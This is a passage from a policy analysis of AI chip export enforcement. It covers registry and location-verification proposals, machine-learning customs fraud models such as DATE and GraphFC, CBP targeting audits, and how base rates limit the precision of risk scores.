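CNAS estimated that a full registry and inspection programme would cost $10 million to $12 million a year, less than half of what CSIS wanted for analysts' software. Most of the money would pay for staff, so the total rises only from $10.9 million for 500 inspections a year to $11.8 million for 5,000. CNAS planned capacity for 30,000, but doing that many would raise the total to about $17 million at its own price of $200 per inspection.

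Owners would also lose the use of a chip for some days, unless BIS lent them a replacement. In 2023, CNAS expected little disruption, because data centres already swapped out failed chips 10 to 100 times as often as the inspections would require. But some newer systems have several processors soldered to one liquid-cooled board, which makes it harder to remove a single chip and post it.

Nvidia's main public objection is about security, and its slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the bill forbids all of these. The June text provides only that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a feature that disables chips outside a permitted area, or anything that meaningfully weakens their cybersecurity, which is not a ban. Foster plans a stricter bill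 next year, under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence to operate, according to Newsroom America. The industry therefore has some reason to see location checks as a first step.

The loss of privacy depends on the mechanism. A timed reply reveals a chip's rough distance from a landmark and nothing about the work it is doing, whereas a government record of every chip's end user would reveal much more about foreign customers. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce must work out how its rules would apply in countries with strict data laws, and it may waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too heavily and certain other conditions hold. Supporters also offer foreign buyers something in return. A July 2025 draft in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) suggested that verifying chips could lead to looser controls and larger shipments for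 partner countries.

Chips already abroad are a bigger gap. The main requirement applies when a company exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so a server that stays in the same rack under the same owner would not be covered. A software update could add location checks to many older chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. Voluntary tools have the same problem, because the customers most willing to use them are the least likely to be diverting chips. CNAS proposed that BIS make regular proof of location a condition of export licences. That would be more useful now than in 2025, because the November rule requires licences for many more buyers. BIS could start with those buyers even if Congress dropped the Act.

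### What tracking would add to a risk model

Tracking could also supply much of the data that risk scoring lacks:

| Proposal | What a risk model would gain |
|---|---|
| Registry | A list of who should hold each chip, to compare with customs declarations and company records |
| Random inspections | Labels for chips that nobody suspected, and so an estimate of the base rate and of recall |
| Notices of resale | Links between successive owners, and warning signs such as a quick resale to a new company |
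| Location verification | A regular result for each chip, including slow replies and silence |

Risk scores would in turn help officials decide which failed checks to pursue. Suppose that 100,000 chips should answer a landmark every month, and that smugglers have diverted 500 of them, which never answer. If repairs, storage and network faults silence 2% of the other 99,500, another 1,990 chips will fail to answer. About one in five silent chips would then be diverted, compared with one in 200 of all the chips. This gives investigators a much better starting point, but they would still have 2,490 silent chips to explain. A model could rank 64 chips that went silent in the same week at a two-month-old company above a single silent chip in a cloud company's data hall of 10,000.

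CNAS suggested a similar mix for inspections, with more checks on risky buyers and fewer on trusted ones. BIS would then need to keep some random checks, or correct its figures for the unequal odds of selection, to estimate how many chips are missing from the whole stock.

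## How accurate customs models are on past records

The best public evidence for machine-learning risk scores comes from the collection of customs duties. Importers who understate the value of their goods pay less duty, and officers can often catch them by comparing the goods with the invoice. As a result, some customs agencies have more than a million labelled declarations, enough to train a model on earlier years and test it on a later one.

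The most detailed published test is of DATE (Dual Attentive Tree-aware Embedding), a model that Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) developed with the Nigeria Customs Service and the World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body for customs agencies. DATE is old for a machine learning model, and a later model has beaten it in most comparisons. But few researchers have had such complete inspection records to test a model on.

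### How DATE scores a declaration

DATE starts from the fields in an ordinary import declaration: importer, broker, country, customs office, HS code, quantity, weight, value and tax. Kim and colleagues added ratios such as value per kilogram and tax as a share of value. They also marked the importers whose past fraud rates were in the highest tenth.

Boosted decision trees then turn the declaration into rules. Each tree in DATE puts a declaration through at most four yes-or-no tests, and each path through the tree is a rule, such as "gross weight over 100 kg and quantity over 5". "Boosted" means the algorithm builds the trees one after another, with each new tree correcting some of the earlier ones' errors. DATE uses 100 trees, so every declaration matches 100 rules, one from each tree.

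An ordinary boosted-tree model adds up the scores of the matching rules. DATE instead passes the rules to a neural network, which can weigh them differently for each shipment. The network represents each rule by 16 numbers and adjusts these in the light of the other rules that the declaration matches. It then gives rule i the attention weight

αᵢ = e^(aᵢ) / (e^(a₁) + e^(a₂) + … + e^(a₁₀₀)),

where aᵢ is a relevance score that the network computes from the rule, the importer and the HS code. The weights always add up to 1. With only three rules, whose relevance scores were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 67%, 24% and 9%. In this way a low value per kilogram can count heavily for smartphones and hardly at all for gravel. WCO (2020) compares the process to running a targeting centre with 100 analysts, whose head pays most attention to the analysts who know the importer and the goods.

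Finally, the network combines the weighted rules with what it has learnt about the importer and the HS code, and produces two outputs. One is the probability that the declaration is fraudulent, and the other is the extra revenue that an inspection would bring in. Training minimises the errors in both at once:

total error = fraud error + c × revenue error + a penalty for large weights,

with c set to 10. An agency can rank shipments by either output. Export enforcement would have little use for the revenue figure, so the results below are for the fraud probability.

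### Results on Nigerian imports

The data covered 1.93 million import declarations from 2013 to 2017. Nigerian officers inspected nearly all of these shipments, so Kim and colleagues could count the frauds that DATE would have missed. They trained the model on declarations from 2013 to 2016 and tested it on about 276,000 from 2017, of which 2.24% were illicit.

| Ranking method | Precision, top 1% | Recall, top 1% | Precision, top 10% | Recall, top 10% |
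|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest declared value | 2.8% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Importer's past fraud rate | 11.4% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 23.3% |
| Anomaly detection | 5.6% | 2.5% | 5.1% | 22.9% |
| Boosted trees alone | 90.0% | 40.2% | 17.6% | 78.4% |
| DATE | 92.7% | 41.3% | 20.2% | 90.3% |

The top 1% came to about 2,760 declarations, of which about 2,560 were illicit. Random selection would have found about 62. Precision drops at 10% largely because there were not enough frauds to fill the list. Only 2.24% of declarations were illicit, so even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of 22.4%. No method could have found more than about 45% of the frauds by inspecting 1% of the declarations. DATE came close to both limits on this test.

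A useful way to compare tests with different base rates is the gain over random selection, often called lift. Suppose an agency inspects a share s of its N shipments, a share b of all shipments is illicit, and the inspections find H illicit ones. Precision is then H/(sN) and recall is H/(bN), so

lift = precision / b = recall / s.

At the top 1%, DATE's lift was about 41. Picking the most valuable shipments, which Kim and colleagues call a widely used method, had a lift of about 1.2, only slightly better than chance.

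Anomaly detection learns what lawful declarations look like and treats unusual ones as suspicious, so it needs no examples of fraud. Its lift was only 2.5, which is a reason for caution about scoring AI chip shipments without labels. Plenty of lawful trade is unusual, and careful fraudsters try to make their declarations look normal.

Most of DATE's success comes from labels and boosted trees, since the trees alone reached 90.0% precision in the top 1%. The neural network helped more in the top 2%, where DATE's precision was 80.8%, compared with 66.2% for the trees. Using more past records also helped, but mainly up to about two years' worth.

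Kim and colleagues did not compare DATE with the choices of experienced officers or with a customs agency's full set of targeting rules. The test therefore shows that the model ranked past declarations well, but not how much it would improve on an agency's existing targeting. The WCO began a live pilot at two Nigerian ports in March 2020.

Front companies often have no trading record, so results for first-time importers are especially relevant to chip smuggling. DATE was more accurate for these importers than for regular traders. Among declarations from importers that did not appear in the training data, all of the top 1% were illicit, and the top 5% contained 90% of the frauds. For importers with more than 250 earlier declarations, 73% of the top 1% were illicit, and the top 5% contained 74% of the frauds. Kim and colleagues suspect that some importers apply for new identity numbers to escape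 a bad record.

### What counted as fraud

DATE mostly targets undervaluation, which Kim and colleagues define broadly to include false countries of origin and false HS codes, such as declaring a television (8% duty) as a duty-free computer monitor. They left out undeclared smuggled goods and goods that importers overvalue to move money abroad. The data also contained only declarations for a single type of goods.

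These frauds leave evidence in the declaration because the price, weight and type of goods are inconsistent. The declaration for a diverted AI server may give the correct price, weight and HS code and misstate only the final user. DATE's results are more relevant to servers that smugglers declare as cheaper goods, but they do not cover servers that cross a border undeclared.

The labels could also be wrong. If an officer missed a fraud or took a bribe to ignore it, the record would show a lawful import. The model would then learn from that mistake, and the test would count the model as correct when it left a similar shipment alone.

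### Did corrected values give the answer away?

The data also had a more serious flaw. When Nigerian officers find undervaluation, they correct the declared value, and the customs system keeps both figures. A technical fault prevented the customs service from extracting the original values. The illicit records therefore contained the values officers had entered after inspection, while the lawful records contained the values importers had declared.

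Suppose an importer declares a car at $10,000 and customs raises the value to $16,600. A model in live use would have only the first figure, but DATE's data contained the second. DATE may therefore have learnt partly to recognise declarations that customs had already corrected. Its perfect precision on first-time importers is consistent with this, because it had no history for them and must have relied on details such as value and weight. But it could also be that new importers are worse at hiding fraud.

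Kim and colleagues found that values and taxes in the illicit records were on average 66% higher than in a typical record, and they thought the corrections explained part of the difference. To test how much this mattered, they multiplied those values and taxes by 0.6, which roughly reverses a 66% increase. In another version, they used random multipliers centred on 0.6. Precision in the top 1% went from about 94% to 92.8% with the fixed multiplier and 95.0% with the random ones. In the top 5%, the share of recoverable revenue that DATE found fell from 84% to between 77% and 78%.

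The experiment makes it unlikely that DATE was simply picking out high values, but it does not rule out a leak. DATE uses the ratio of tax to value, which does not change when both are multiplied by 0.6. In one published example, DATE judged a used Toyota 98% likely to be illicit, and one of the two most heavily weighted rules required tax to be below 0.18% of value. If the officers' corrections left a trace in that ratio, the multiplication would not have removed it.

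The rescaling could also have created a new pattern that a model might learn to recognise. Kim and colleagues cut the illicit values by roughly 40% and left the lawful ones unchanged, whereas real importers understate values by very different amounts. To check whether models learned this pattern, they would need the original declarations, which they expected to get from the live pilot.

### The same model in three countries

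A further check comes from Singh, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *GraphFC*, who include several of DATE's developers. They tested DATE on import records from three countries, which they call A, B and C. They also built a newer model, GraphFC, for agencies that inspect few shipments and so have few labels. The precision figures in this table are for the top 1% of declarations:

| Country | Illicit share of all records | DATE, all labels | DATE, 5% of labels | GraphFC, 5% of labels |
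|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2% | 8.1% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| B | 4.1% | 93.7% | 15.2% | 40.1% |
| C | 8.2% | 81.0% | 80.3% | 86.9% |

Country B appears to be Nigeria. Its records cover 165,202 importers, and the Nigerian data covers 165,305. The years overlap, and DATE's scores on the two datasets are nearly the same. The result for B may therefore be a repeat of the original test, including any flaws in the data.

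In country C, DATE's precision was high, but so was the rate of fraud. The published figures imply that about 9.5% of C's test records were illicit, so choosing records at random would have been right almost one time in ten. DATE's lift, which is its precision divided by that of random choice, was 8.5 out of a possible 10.5 or so.

DATE's results were most discouraging in Country A. Even with every label available, more than nine in ten of the declarations at the top of its list were lawful, and the top 1% contained only 6.4% of the frauds. That is 6.4 times as many as a random 1% would contain, so the list could still help an agency choose its inspections, but smugglers would have little to fear from a system that missed 94% of them. The small number of importers may be one reason for the poor performance. Country A had only 8,699, who filed more than 200 declarations each on average, and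 DATE had also struggled more with frequent importers in Nigeria.

This spread matters more than any single score, because an agency that read only the Nigerian results might expect nine out of ten inspections to succeed even if its own trade was more like country A's.

### Learning from few labels

Nigeria's near-complete inspections are unusual. Singh and colleagues cite figures for 90 countries, about 40% of which physically inspect less than 5% of shipments. They hid 95% of the training labels to simulate such a country, and DATE's precision in country B fell from 93.7% to 15.2%.

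GraphFC recovers some of the loss by also learning from declarations without labels. It treats each declaration as a point in a network and links it to two further points, one for its importer and one for its HS code. Two declarations by the same importer are therefore two steps apart. The model then works in three stages:

1. Boosted trees turn each declaration into a set of rules, as in DATE.
2. The model repeatedly mixes each point's numbers with those of its neighbours. During this stage it learns to make linked points similar and unlinked points different, which requires no inspection results.
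3. It uses the available labels to adjust the network so that it predicts fraud and revenue.

In GraphFC, an inspection result can affect the score of an uninspected declaration that shares an importer or type of goods with the inspected one. In country B, GraphFC's precision was 40.1%, more than twice DATE's. In country A, it was no better than DATE in the top 1%, although a variant reached 5.0%.

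GraphFC also did much better than DATE on new importers in country B, where they made up about half of the importers in the test. Among their declarations, GraphFC's precision in the top 1% was 53.9%, compared with 6.6% for DATE. In country A, however, GraphFC did slightly worse than DATE on new importers, with 4.9% against 6.6%. An agency with few labels cannot count on DATE to repeat its perfect score on first-time importers in the original Nigerian test.

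GraphFC's approach is attractive for export enforcement because its network could in principle include the shared addresses, directors and phone numbers that expose shell companies, as well as importers and HS codes. But the test was easier than real enforcement in two ways. Singh and colleagues chose the 5% of labels at random, whereas an agency's labels come from the shipments its officers already suspected. Even in country A, that 5% would also contain roughly 700 or 800 illicit declarations, while public prosecutions for diverting AI chips supply only a handful of examples.

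### Synthetic data and the studies of 2025

The WCO later released LITE DATE, a simpler version of its model that agencies could run without powerful computers. The WCO's *An analytic model for fraud detection and advanced online course* reports that LITE DATE had a recall of 79.9% and a precision of 20.8% on a dataset in which about 7% of declarations were illicit. That means its lift was about 3, and it would have sent about 27% of declarations to inspectors.

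However, the 100,000 declarations and their inspection results were synthetic. A model can do well on such data by rediscovering the patterns the program used to generate it. The exercise is useful for teaching customs staff to train and run a model, but the error rates are not evidence about real smugglers.

In *Predicting Customs Fraud Using Machine Learning and Mirror Analysis in Togo*, Tchila, Agbanho and Bouwe (2025) combined records from Togo's revenue authority with United Nations trade statistics. Mirror analysis compares one country's reported exports with its trading partner's reported imports, and a large gap may indicate fraud. They concluded that mirror analysis and machine learning improve detection. The comparison would be less useful for an AI server that a smuggler diverts after a lawful import, because the export and import records for the lawful shipment would match.

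*Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) also reports high scores, in this case for detecting contaminated plastic waste that traders declare as more valuable plastic. The model searched for products whose traded volume rose as their unit price fell, and it identified high-risk segments of trade with 89% precision and 92% recall. These scores are not comparable with DATE's because they do not measure what share of the suspicious shipments contained waste.

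*Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) studies trade in chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which are controlled by an international treaty, using anomaly detection and related methods that need no labels. From 100,000 trade records, the system flagged 1,288 shipments for priority review. As evidence of the method's sensitivity, the study cites its detection of a surge of very large trades in early 2021, when new American rules on such chemicals were taking effect. This suggests that the method can detect a change in the market, but only inspections could show how many of the 1,288 shipments broke the law.

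### Tests on export-controlled goods

For export-controlled goods, nobody appears to have published a test like DATE's, with inspection results for nearly every shipment. The existing work consists of proposals and small pilots, most for nuclear or military goods.

One of the clearest proposals is *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods*, a *World Customs Journal* article by Nelson, a former analyst at BIS and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It starts from the mismatch between HS codes and export control lists. Governments designed HS codes for charging tariffs, so the codes rarely mention the technical specifications that determine whether an item is controlled. One code can cover both controlled and ordinary goods, and exporters may ship the same controlled item under several codes.

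Nelson proposes training a separate model for each type of controlled item. An agency would gather past exports that traders had declared as that item and note their HS codes. It would add ordinary shipments under the most common of those codes, then train a random forest, a large group of decision trees that vote on each shipment. Because controlled goods are rare, it would also create artificial examples by blending the features of similar controlled shipments. An exporter whose shipment resembled the controlled item but had no licence would then attract attention.

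Nelson (2021), in *Improving Strategic Trade Detection and Classification through Machine Learning*, described the study as "limited to a theoretical exercise" and measured no accuracy. As Nelson acknowledges, the proposed labels would come from exporters' own declarations, which contain both mistakes and deliberate errors. A model trained on them might detect AI servers that an exporter had declared as ordinary computers. It would be less suited to detecting servers declared as tea, because its training data would come only from the HS codes that exporters of AI servers commonly use. It also would not identify a correctly declared server going to a front company, because it predicts what the goods are, not who will end up with them.

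The closest thing to a real test is a pilot by two American nonprofits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS). The pilot used commercial shipping records, which name the sender and recipient, to look for companies buying equipment for nuclear weapons programmes (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021, *Signals in the Noise*).

One of the pilot's models recognised shipments by companies already on government lists, even when the records misspelt or shortened their names. It used other details, such as the address, the goods and the trading partners. In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments, it flagged 46, and analysts found that two were false alarms, a precision of about 96%. The model also found about twice as many shipments by listed companies as a conventional name search. But it was poor at finding companies that were not on the lists, so it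 would be of little help against a new front company.

Another model, an autoencoder, searched for unknown companies. An autoencoder compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. The researchers trained it on shipments that did not involve companies with reported links to weapons programmes. It learnt to rebuild ordinary records well, so the researchers treated a large error in rebuilding a new record as a sign of risk. The model produced 50 new leads from 4.3 million records, and the US government later added at least four of the companies the model had identified to the Entity List.

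If each lead was a separate company, at least 8% proved important enough to list. That is encouraging for a search through millions of records, and better than the weak performance of anomaly detection in Nigeria might suggest. The model flagged one company near a nuclear site that had bought lathes, valves and measuring devices. Analysts had missed it because it had no recorded trade with known weapons buyers. The Commerce Department later took action against two of its suppliers. The remaining leads may include other offenders or innocent firms, and the model's recall is unknown.

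In one investigation, C4ADS started with 55 Pakistani companies that the US or Japanese government had identified as nuclear buyers, found their foreign suppliers, and then looked for those suppliers' other Pakistani customers. This produced 3,080 companies, at least six of which later appeared on the Entity List. Sharing a supplier with a known nuclear buyer is therefore a weak sign by itself that a company is one too, and officials would need much more information to decide which of the 3,080 to investigate.

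A model's labels may not match what it is meant to find, as in a small project on Russian arms exports. Gunn's *Using Machine Learning to Tackle Arms Proliferation In Russian Trade Data* describes how a team spent eight weeks training a model on trade records that included 59 companies known to export or forward arms. The model suggested 50 more companies, many of which had military-related descriptions in a Russian company register. But the 59 were legal exporters, and the team had to assume that illegal ones would look similar in the data, which Gunn admits "might have been a big leap". Finding more military companies therefore does not show that the model could identify illegal exporters.

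Customs agencies can screen strategic goods without machine learning. Dutch Customs has used an algorithm made of if-then rules since 2013, according to *Detect risks in customs declarations for compliance with authorisation requirement*, a page on the Dutch government's Algorithm Register website. Staff write the rules with subject experts, for instance to stop a shipment whose weight is abnormal. At least two employees check each set of rules before use, and a customs officer reviews every declaration that matches. A new model for AI chips would have to outperform such rules to justify its cost.

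BIS could test that on its own records. *Detecting Anti-dumping Circumvention* (2022), a study of how exporters evade import duties, kept the European Union's investigations out of its model and used them only to check the results. BIS could similarly train a model on records up to the end of 2024 and see how high it ranked the companies that investigators exposed in 2025 and 2026. The test would miss smugglers nobody has caught, but it would show whether the model could have found known offenders sooner than the agency's existing methods did.

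## How accuracy falls when the target is rare

The precision of a risk score depends on the base rate as well as the model. In the customs tests, about 1% to 10% of declarations were illicit, so there were plenty to find with a good ranking. CBP looks for something far rarer when it scores sea cargo for threats to national security. More than 13 million containers arrived at US seaports in fiscal year 2011, yet by late 2012 CBP had never found a true security threat in a container.

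CBP's Automated Targeting System offers a rare look at a large targeting system in daily use, and it shows how hard it is to measure accuracy when the target almost never appears. But it scores this cargo with weighted rules, so its record doesn't show what a trained model could do.

### The error rates in the 2012 audit

In its October 2012 audit, GAO published two error rates that CBP had calculated for summer 2011 to spring 2012. Among examined shipments that contained a potential threat, the system scored 93.7% as medium or low risk and 6.3% as high risk. Among examined shipments without a threat, it scored 3.6% as high risk.

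According to the audit's full text, CBP split the shipments it had examined into those with a threat and those without, then counted the high scores in each group. So 6.3% is a recall and 3.6% is a false positive rate, both for examined shipments only. The audit's one-page summary instead describes both measures as shares of the high-risk shipments, which would make them measures of precision.

High scores were 1.75 times (6.3/3.6) as common among shipments with a threat as among those without. Random scoring would have given a ratio of 1. CBP had set no target for either rate, so GAO could not say whether the results were bad enough to require new rules.

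### Stand-ins for terrorist weapons

CBP had no terrorist shipments to test its rules on, so it used substitutes. A consulting firm it hired in 2005 defined a "proxy" threat as a shipment with signs of materials or behaviour similar to a terrorist shipment's in physical attributes, magnitude and intent. The error rates measure how often the system gave these proxies a high score.

GAO pointed out that nobody could check whether the proxy shipments resembled real terrorist shipments. Some of the rules look for links between the companies in a shipment and known terrorists. Such a rule might expose a real plot without helping to find an ordinary smuggler, in which case 6.3% would understate the system's value. The figure would overstate it if terrorists hid their cargo better than the people behind the proxy shipments did. When GAO reported, CBP working groups were revising the agency's definitions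 of a threat and of "national security".

Export enforcement needs proxies less, because investigators have found real diversions of AI chips. But those cases involve smugglers who got caught, so they could still be a poor guide to diversions that haven't been detected.

### Why examined shipments can mislead

Officers examine high-risk shipments and others they pick based on their own research, recent seizures or local knowledge, not at random. Some ports also scan containers regardless of risk, for instance every seventh one off a ship. In all, CBP scanned about 4% of arriving containers in fiscal year 2011.

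High scores are therefore much more common among examined shipments than among the rest. The system gave a high score to 3.6% of the examined shipments without a threat, but to less than 1% of all sea shipments from 2009 to 2013, according to GAO's January 2015 audit.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the results. Suppose officers examine every shipment the system rates high-risk and 4% of the harmless shipments it does not. Because their own research is good, they also examine 15% of the threats the system missed.

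| | With a threat | Without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| All shipments | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| High risk, all examined | 10 | 150 |
| Other shipments examined | 149 | 3,994 |
| High-risk share of examined shipments | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| High-risk share of all shipments | 1.0% | 0.15% |

The rates among the examined shipments match the audit's exactly. But across all shipments, the system's recall is only 1%, and a high score is 6.7 times as common among threats as among harmless shipments. In this example, the published figures overstate how well the system catches threats and understate how informative a high score is.

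If the officers had no special skill and examined only 4% of the missed threats, the same published rates would imply a recall of about 0.3% and a ratio of 1.8. The ratio could be even lower if officers searched high-risk shipments more thoroughly than others, because they would then overlook more threats in low-scoring shipments and record those shipments as harmless.

Random inspections avoid this problem. Under its Compliance Measurement Program, CBP picks imports at random and checks whether they comply with trade and supply chain security laws. GAO judged the sampling method statistically valid. In 2004 GAO recommended random inspections that officers could not waive. In 2006 CBP still had no automated way to compare the results of random and targeted inspections. In 2008 it introduced a system for recording both.

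The random sample works well for common offences. Based on the sample, an estimated 98.9% of imports in fiscal year 2010 complied with trade laws in all material respects, so the base rate of material violations was about 1.1%. A sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain no terrorist weapons, so it could not be used to measure recall for them. The sample also covers imports, whereas the chips at issue are leaving the country or never enter it.

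### The earlier 20% and the test of workload

CBP's previous set of weights had a recall of about 20% among examined shipments from late fiscal year 2009 through 2010, while recall for the set that replaced it in early 2011 was generally below 10%. CBP assessed the two sets with different methods, and GAO reported that nobody could tell how much of the drop came from the change of method. GAO also gave no false positive rate for the older set, which matters because a system can raise its recall simply by flagging more shipments.

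CBP designed five candidate sets of weights and concentrated on two that used newly required data from importers and current information on countries of interest. It then estimated how many shipments each set would score as high risk, and so how much work each would create for officers at the ports. It did not run both sets on the same past shipments with the same definition of a threat, which would have allowed a fair comparison. It had no document to show that its final choice was more effective than the other set.

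An estimate of workload says almost nothing about recall when threats are rare. If b is the base rate, the share of shipments that a system flags is

share flagged = b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate.

With one threat in a million shipments, the first term is negligible. Two sets of weights that each flag 0.5% of shipments would give officers the same workload, even if one flagged 40% of the threats and the other flagged 2%.

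### Later audits of sea, air and land cargo

GAO says CBP's 2015 procedures require it to review the weights if they miss their performance target for two quarters in a row. GAO's public account doesn't give the target or any results, so outsiders cannot tell whether accuracy has improved.

The records behind such measurements also contained errors. For its January 2015 audit, GAO reviewed 40 high-risk shipments recorded as waived, meaning that officers had decided an examination was unnecessary. Officers had actually waived 28 of them. GAO also checked 40 high-risk shipments that CBP's data listed as neither examined nor waived, and the listing was right for only two. Most of the others had not been high risk when they arrived or had never come to the United States.

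For air cargo, CBP and the Transportation Security Administration use the same targeting system to look for bombs and other dangers before a plane is loaded. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021) draws on a random sample of about 3.3 million shipments from 2019. The system selected 0.42% of shipments for analyst review, and CBP held 0.001%, or about one in 400 of those selected. Nearly two-thirds of the selected shipments matched no active rule or other risk tool. CBP officials said this could happen when a carrier left out some information and supplied it later, because the shipment stayed on the list until an analyst cleared it.

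These figures also describe workload. The rate of holds is not the precision, because a hold means that an analyst wanted more information or further screening. FreightWaves reported that, at the time, CBP had never had to order a carrier not to load a shipment. CBP officials told GAO that they did not think a systematic statistical test of the rules was possible, because each rule's circumstances were unique. They relied on panels that considered how often a rule led to a referral, what came of the referrals and whether the threat was still current.

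Some referrals could not have provided trustworthy labels. *CBP's ACAS Program Did Not Always Prevent Air Carriers from Transporting High-Risk Cargo* (2020), an audit by the DHS inspector general, examined 309 referrals made to airlines in fiscal years 2017 and 2018. The airlines did not fully resolve 138 of them. In 70 cases they did not tell CBP how they had screened the cargo, and in 42 they used an inappropriate method.

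GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) found that CBP aimed to inspect every high-risk commercial vehicle at land crossings but had not clearly defined "high risk". By January 2026, CBP had replaced its inspection and examination rates with measures of how often its scanners break down and how long they stay out of use. GAO accepted these measures for managing the equipment, but they do not show whether officers scan the right vehicles. GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) also found that the Department of Homeland Security had not fully assessed how well its approach to ships and sea cargo worked.

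### From error rates to precision

Bayes' rule gives the precision of a flag at any base rate. Out of N shipments, a system correctly flags N × b × recall illicit ones and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × false positive rate lawful ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a flagged shipment is illicit:

odds after a flag = b / (1 − b) × recall / false positive rate.

The first fraction is the odds before the score is known, and the second is the factor by which a flag multiplies them. At a base rate of 1 in 50, the odds start at 1 to 49. A high score in the audited system multiplies them by 1.75, which gives odds of 1.75 to 49, or a precision of 1.75/50.75 = 3.4%.

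DATE, the neural network tested on Nigerian customs records, had much better rates. When it flagged the top 10% of declarations, its recall was 90.3% and its false positive rate was about 8.2%, so a flag multiplied the odds by about 11. When it flagged the top 1%, its recall was 41.3% and its false positive rate was about 0.075%, so a flag multiplied the odds by about 550.

To apply these numbers to AI chips is to assume that a model could tell diverted servers from lawful ones as well as DATE told undervalued imports from honest ones. Nobody has shown that. CBP's factor of 1.75 comes from proxy threats in sea cargo and is no better established for chips. With that assumption, the results are as follows:

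| Flag | Multiplies the odds by | Precision at a base rate of 1 in 50 | Precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk score in CBP's system | 1.75 | 3.4% | 0.17% |
| DATE at its 10% threshold | 11 | 18% | 1.1% |
| DATE at its 1% threshold | 550 | 92% | 36% |

The scores are equally good in both columns, and only the number of illicit shipments differs. If smugglers diverted 100 of 100,000 shipments, CBP's rules would flag about 3,600 shipments and find six of the diversions. DATE at its 10% threshold would find 90, but officers would have to check more than 8,200 shipments. At its 1% threshold, DATE would flag about 116 shipments, 41 of them diverted, and miss the other 59 diversions.

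That last list is so short because the calculation keeps the cut-off score from the Nigerian test, and only about 0.12% of these shipments would exceed it. If an agency instead inspected the top 1%, or 1,000 shipments, its precision could not exceed 10%, because there are only 100 diversions to find.

The factor of 550 is also the least certain of the three. It depends on DATE having raised only about 200 false alarms among some 270,000 lawful declarations, in data where customs officers' corrections may have revealed some of the answers. Underestimating the false positive rate lowers precision more when the target is rarer. If the rate were twice as high, precision would fall from 92% to 85% at a base rate of 1 in 50, and from 36% to 22% at 1 in 1,000.

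DATE did far worse in the country that Singh and colleagues call A, where ranking in the top 1% multiplied the odds of fraud by only about 7. The same factor for chips would give a precision of 12.5% at a base rate of 1 in 50, and 0.7% at 1 in 1,000.

### Which base rate fits AI servers

Nobody has measured what share of AI server shipments are heading for a forbidden buyer, but it could be far higher than the share of containers that hold weapons. Prosecutors have described repeated, very valuable shipments, and uncertain estimates of the number of smuggled chips range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands a year. A higher share would be an important advantage for risk scoring. If a few per cent of the shipments it scores are heading for a forbidden buyer, even a mediocre model can produce a useful list, whereas a very good model searching for one container among millions would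 produce mostly false alarms.

The estimates count chips, but a risk score applies to shipments or companies. Suppose exporters ship 1 million chips in a year and smugglers take 50,000 of them, or 5%. If lawful shipments contain 500 chips on average and smuggled ones 50, there are 1,900 lawful shipments and 1,000 smuggled ones, so the base rate by shipment is 34%. If smugglers instead bought in larger lots than honest customers, the base rate by shipment would be below 5%.

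Counting companies gives yet another base rate. CBP runs a trusted-trader programme that inspects members less often in return for meeting security standards. About 4% of members were involved in at least one security incident between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of a GAO audit, which also found the incident data incomplete and prone to duplication. GAO notes that members accounted for more than half of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023, so the share of their shipments with an incident is presumably far below 4%. The 4% figure may suit decisions about which companies to audit, but it would greatly exaggerate the risk in any one container.

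An agency can also raise the base rate by scoring only a group of shipments in which diversion is more common. Suppose 20,000 shipments of AI servers leave in a year and smugglers divert 100, or 1 in 200. A flag that multiplies the odds by 11 would have a precision of about 5%. If 80 of the 100 diversions were among the 1,000 shipments to companies less than a year old, the base rate in that group would be 8%, and the same flag would have a precision of about 49%.

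The drawbacks are that the agency would not look at the other 20 diversions and that the flag would probably be less informative within the group. If the factor of 11 came partly from detecting new companies, that clue would no longer separate one shipment from another, and an analyst who still multiplied by 11 would count it twice.

Enforcement can also change the base rate. If it deterred most smugglers and the rate fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000, the precision of a model like DATE at its 10% threshold would fall from 18% to 1.1%, even though the model was as good as before. Officials who watched only precision might conclude that the model had stopped working. They would see the same fall if smugglers had learned to avoid being flagged.

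Random checks could distinguish between these explanations, but only if they found enough diversions. At a base rate of 1 in 50, inspectors would find about 20 diversions in 1,000 random checks, assuming they recognised every one. If the model had flagged eight of the 20, its estimated recall would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, inspectors would need 20,000 checks to find as many. That would take about 20 years at the pace of BIS's end-use checks in 2021, which was about 1,000 a year.

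## Whether better risk scores lead officials to catch more

After a risk score flags a shipment, officials still have to open a case, gather evidence and then seize the goods, fine the exporter or blacklist the buyer. On one view, export enforcement fails mostly at these later steps, because BIS already has leads but lacks investigators, intelligence, legal authority and sometimes the willingness to act.

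In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, Chung (2025), a former US intelligence officer, calls BIS chronically understaffed and underfunded and thinks the main need is to apply existing rules consistently. Staff shortages have also slowed the agency's licensing. The number of licences it processed fell by about 25% as reviews stretched over months, according to Transport Topics. Legal authority is another problem because the evidence is often abroad. BIS agents have no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore, so an end-use check there depends on the host government and the buyer cooperating.

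The number of diversions an agency stops also depends on how often it acts on what its agents find. If agents open 20 investigations a month and half are sound, they find at most ten diversions. If the agency acts on four in five of those, it stops eight. If it acts on one in five, it stops two, and even a perfect risk score would raise that only to four.

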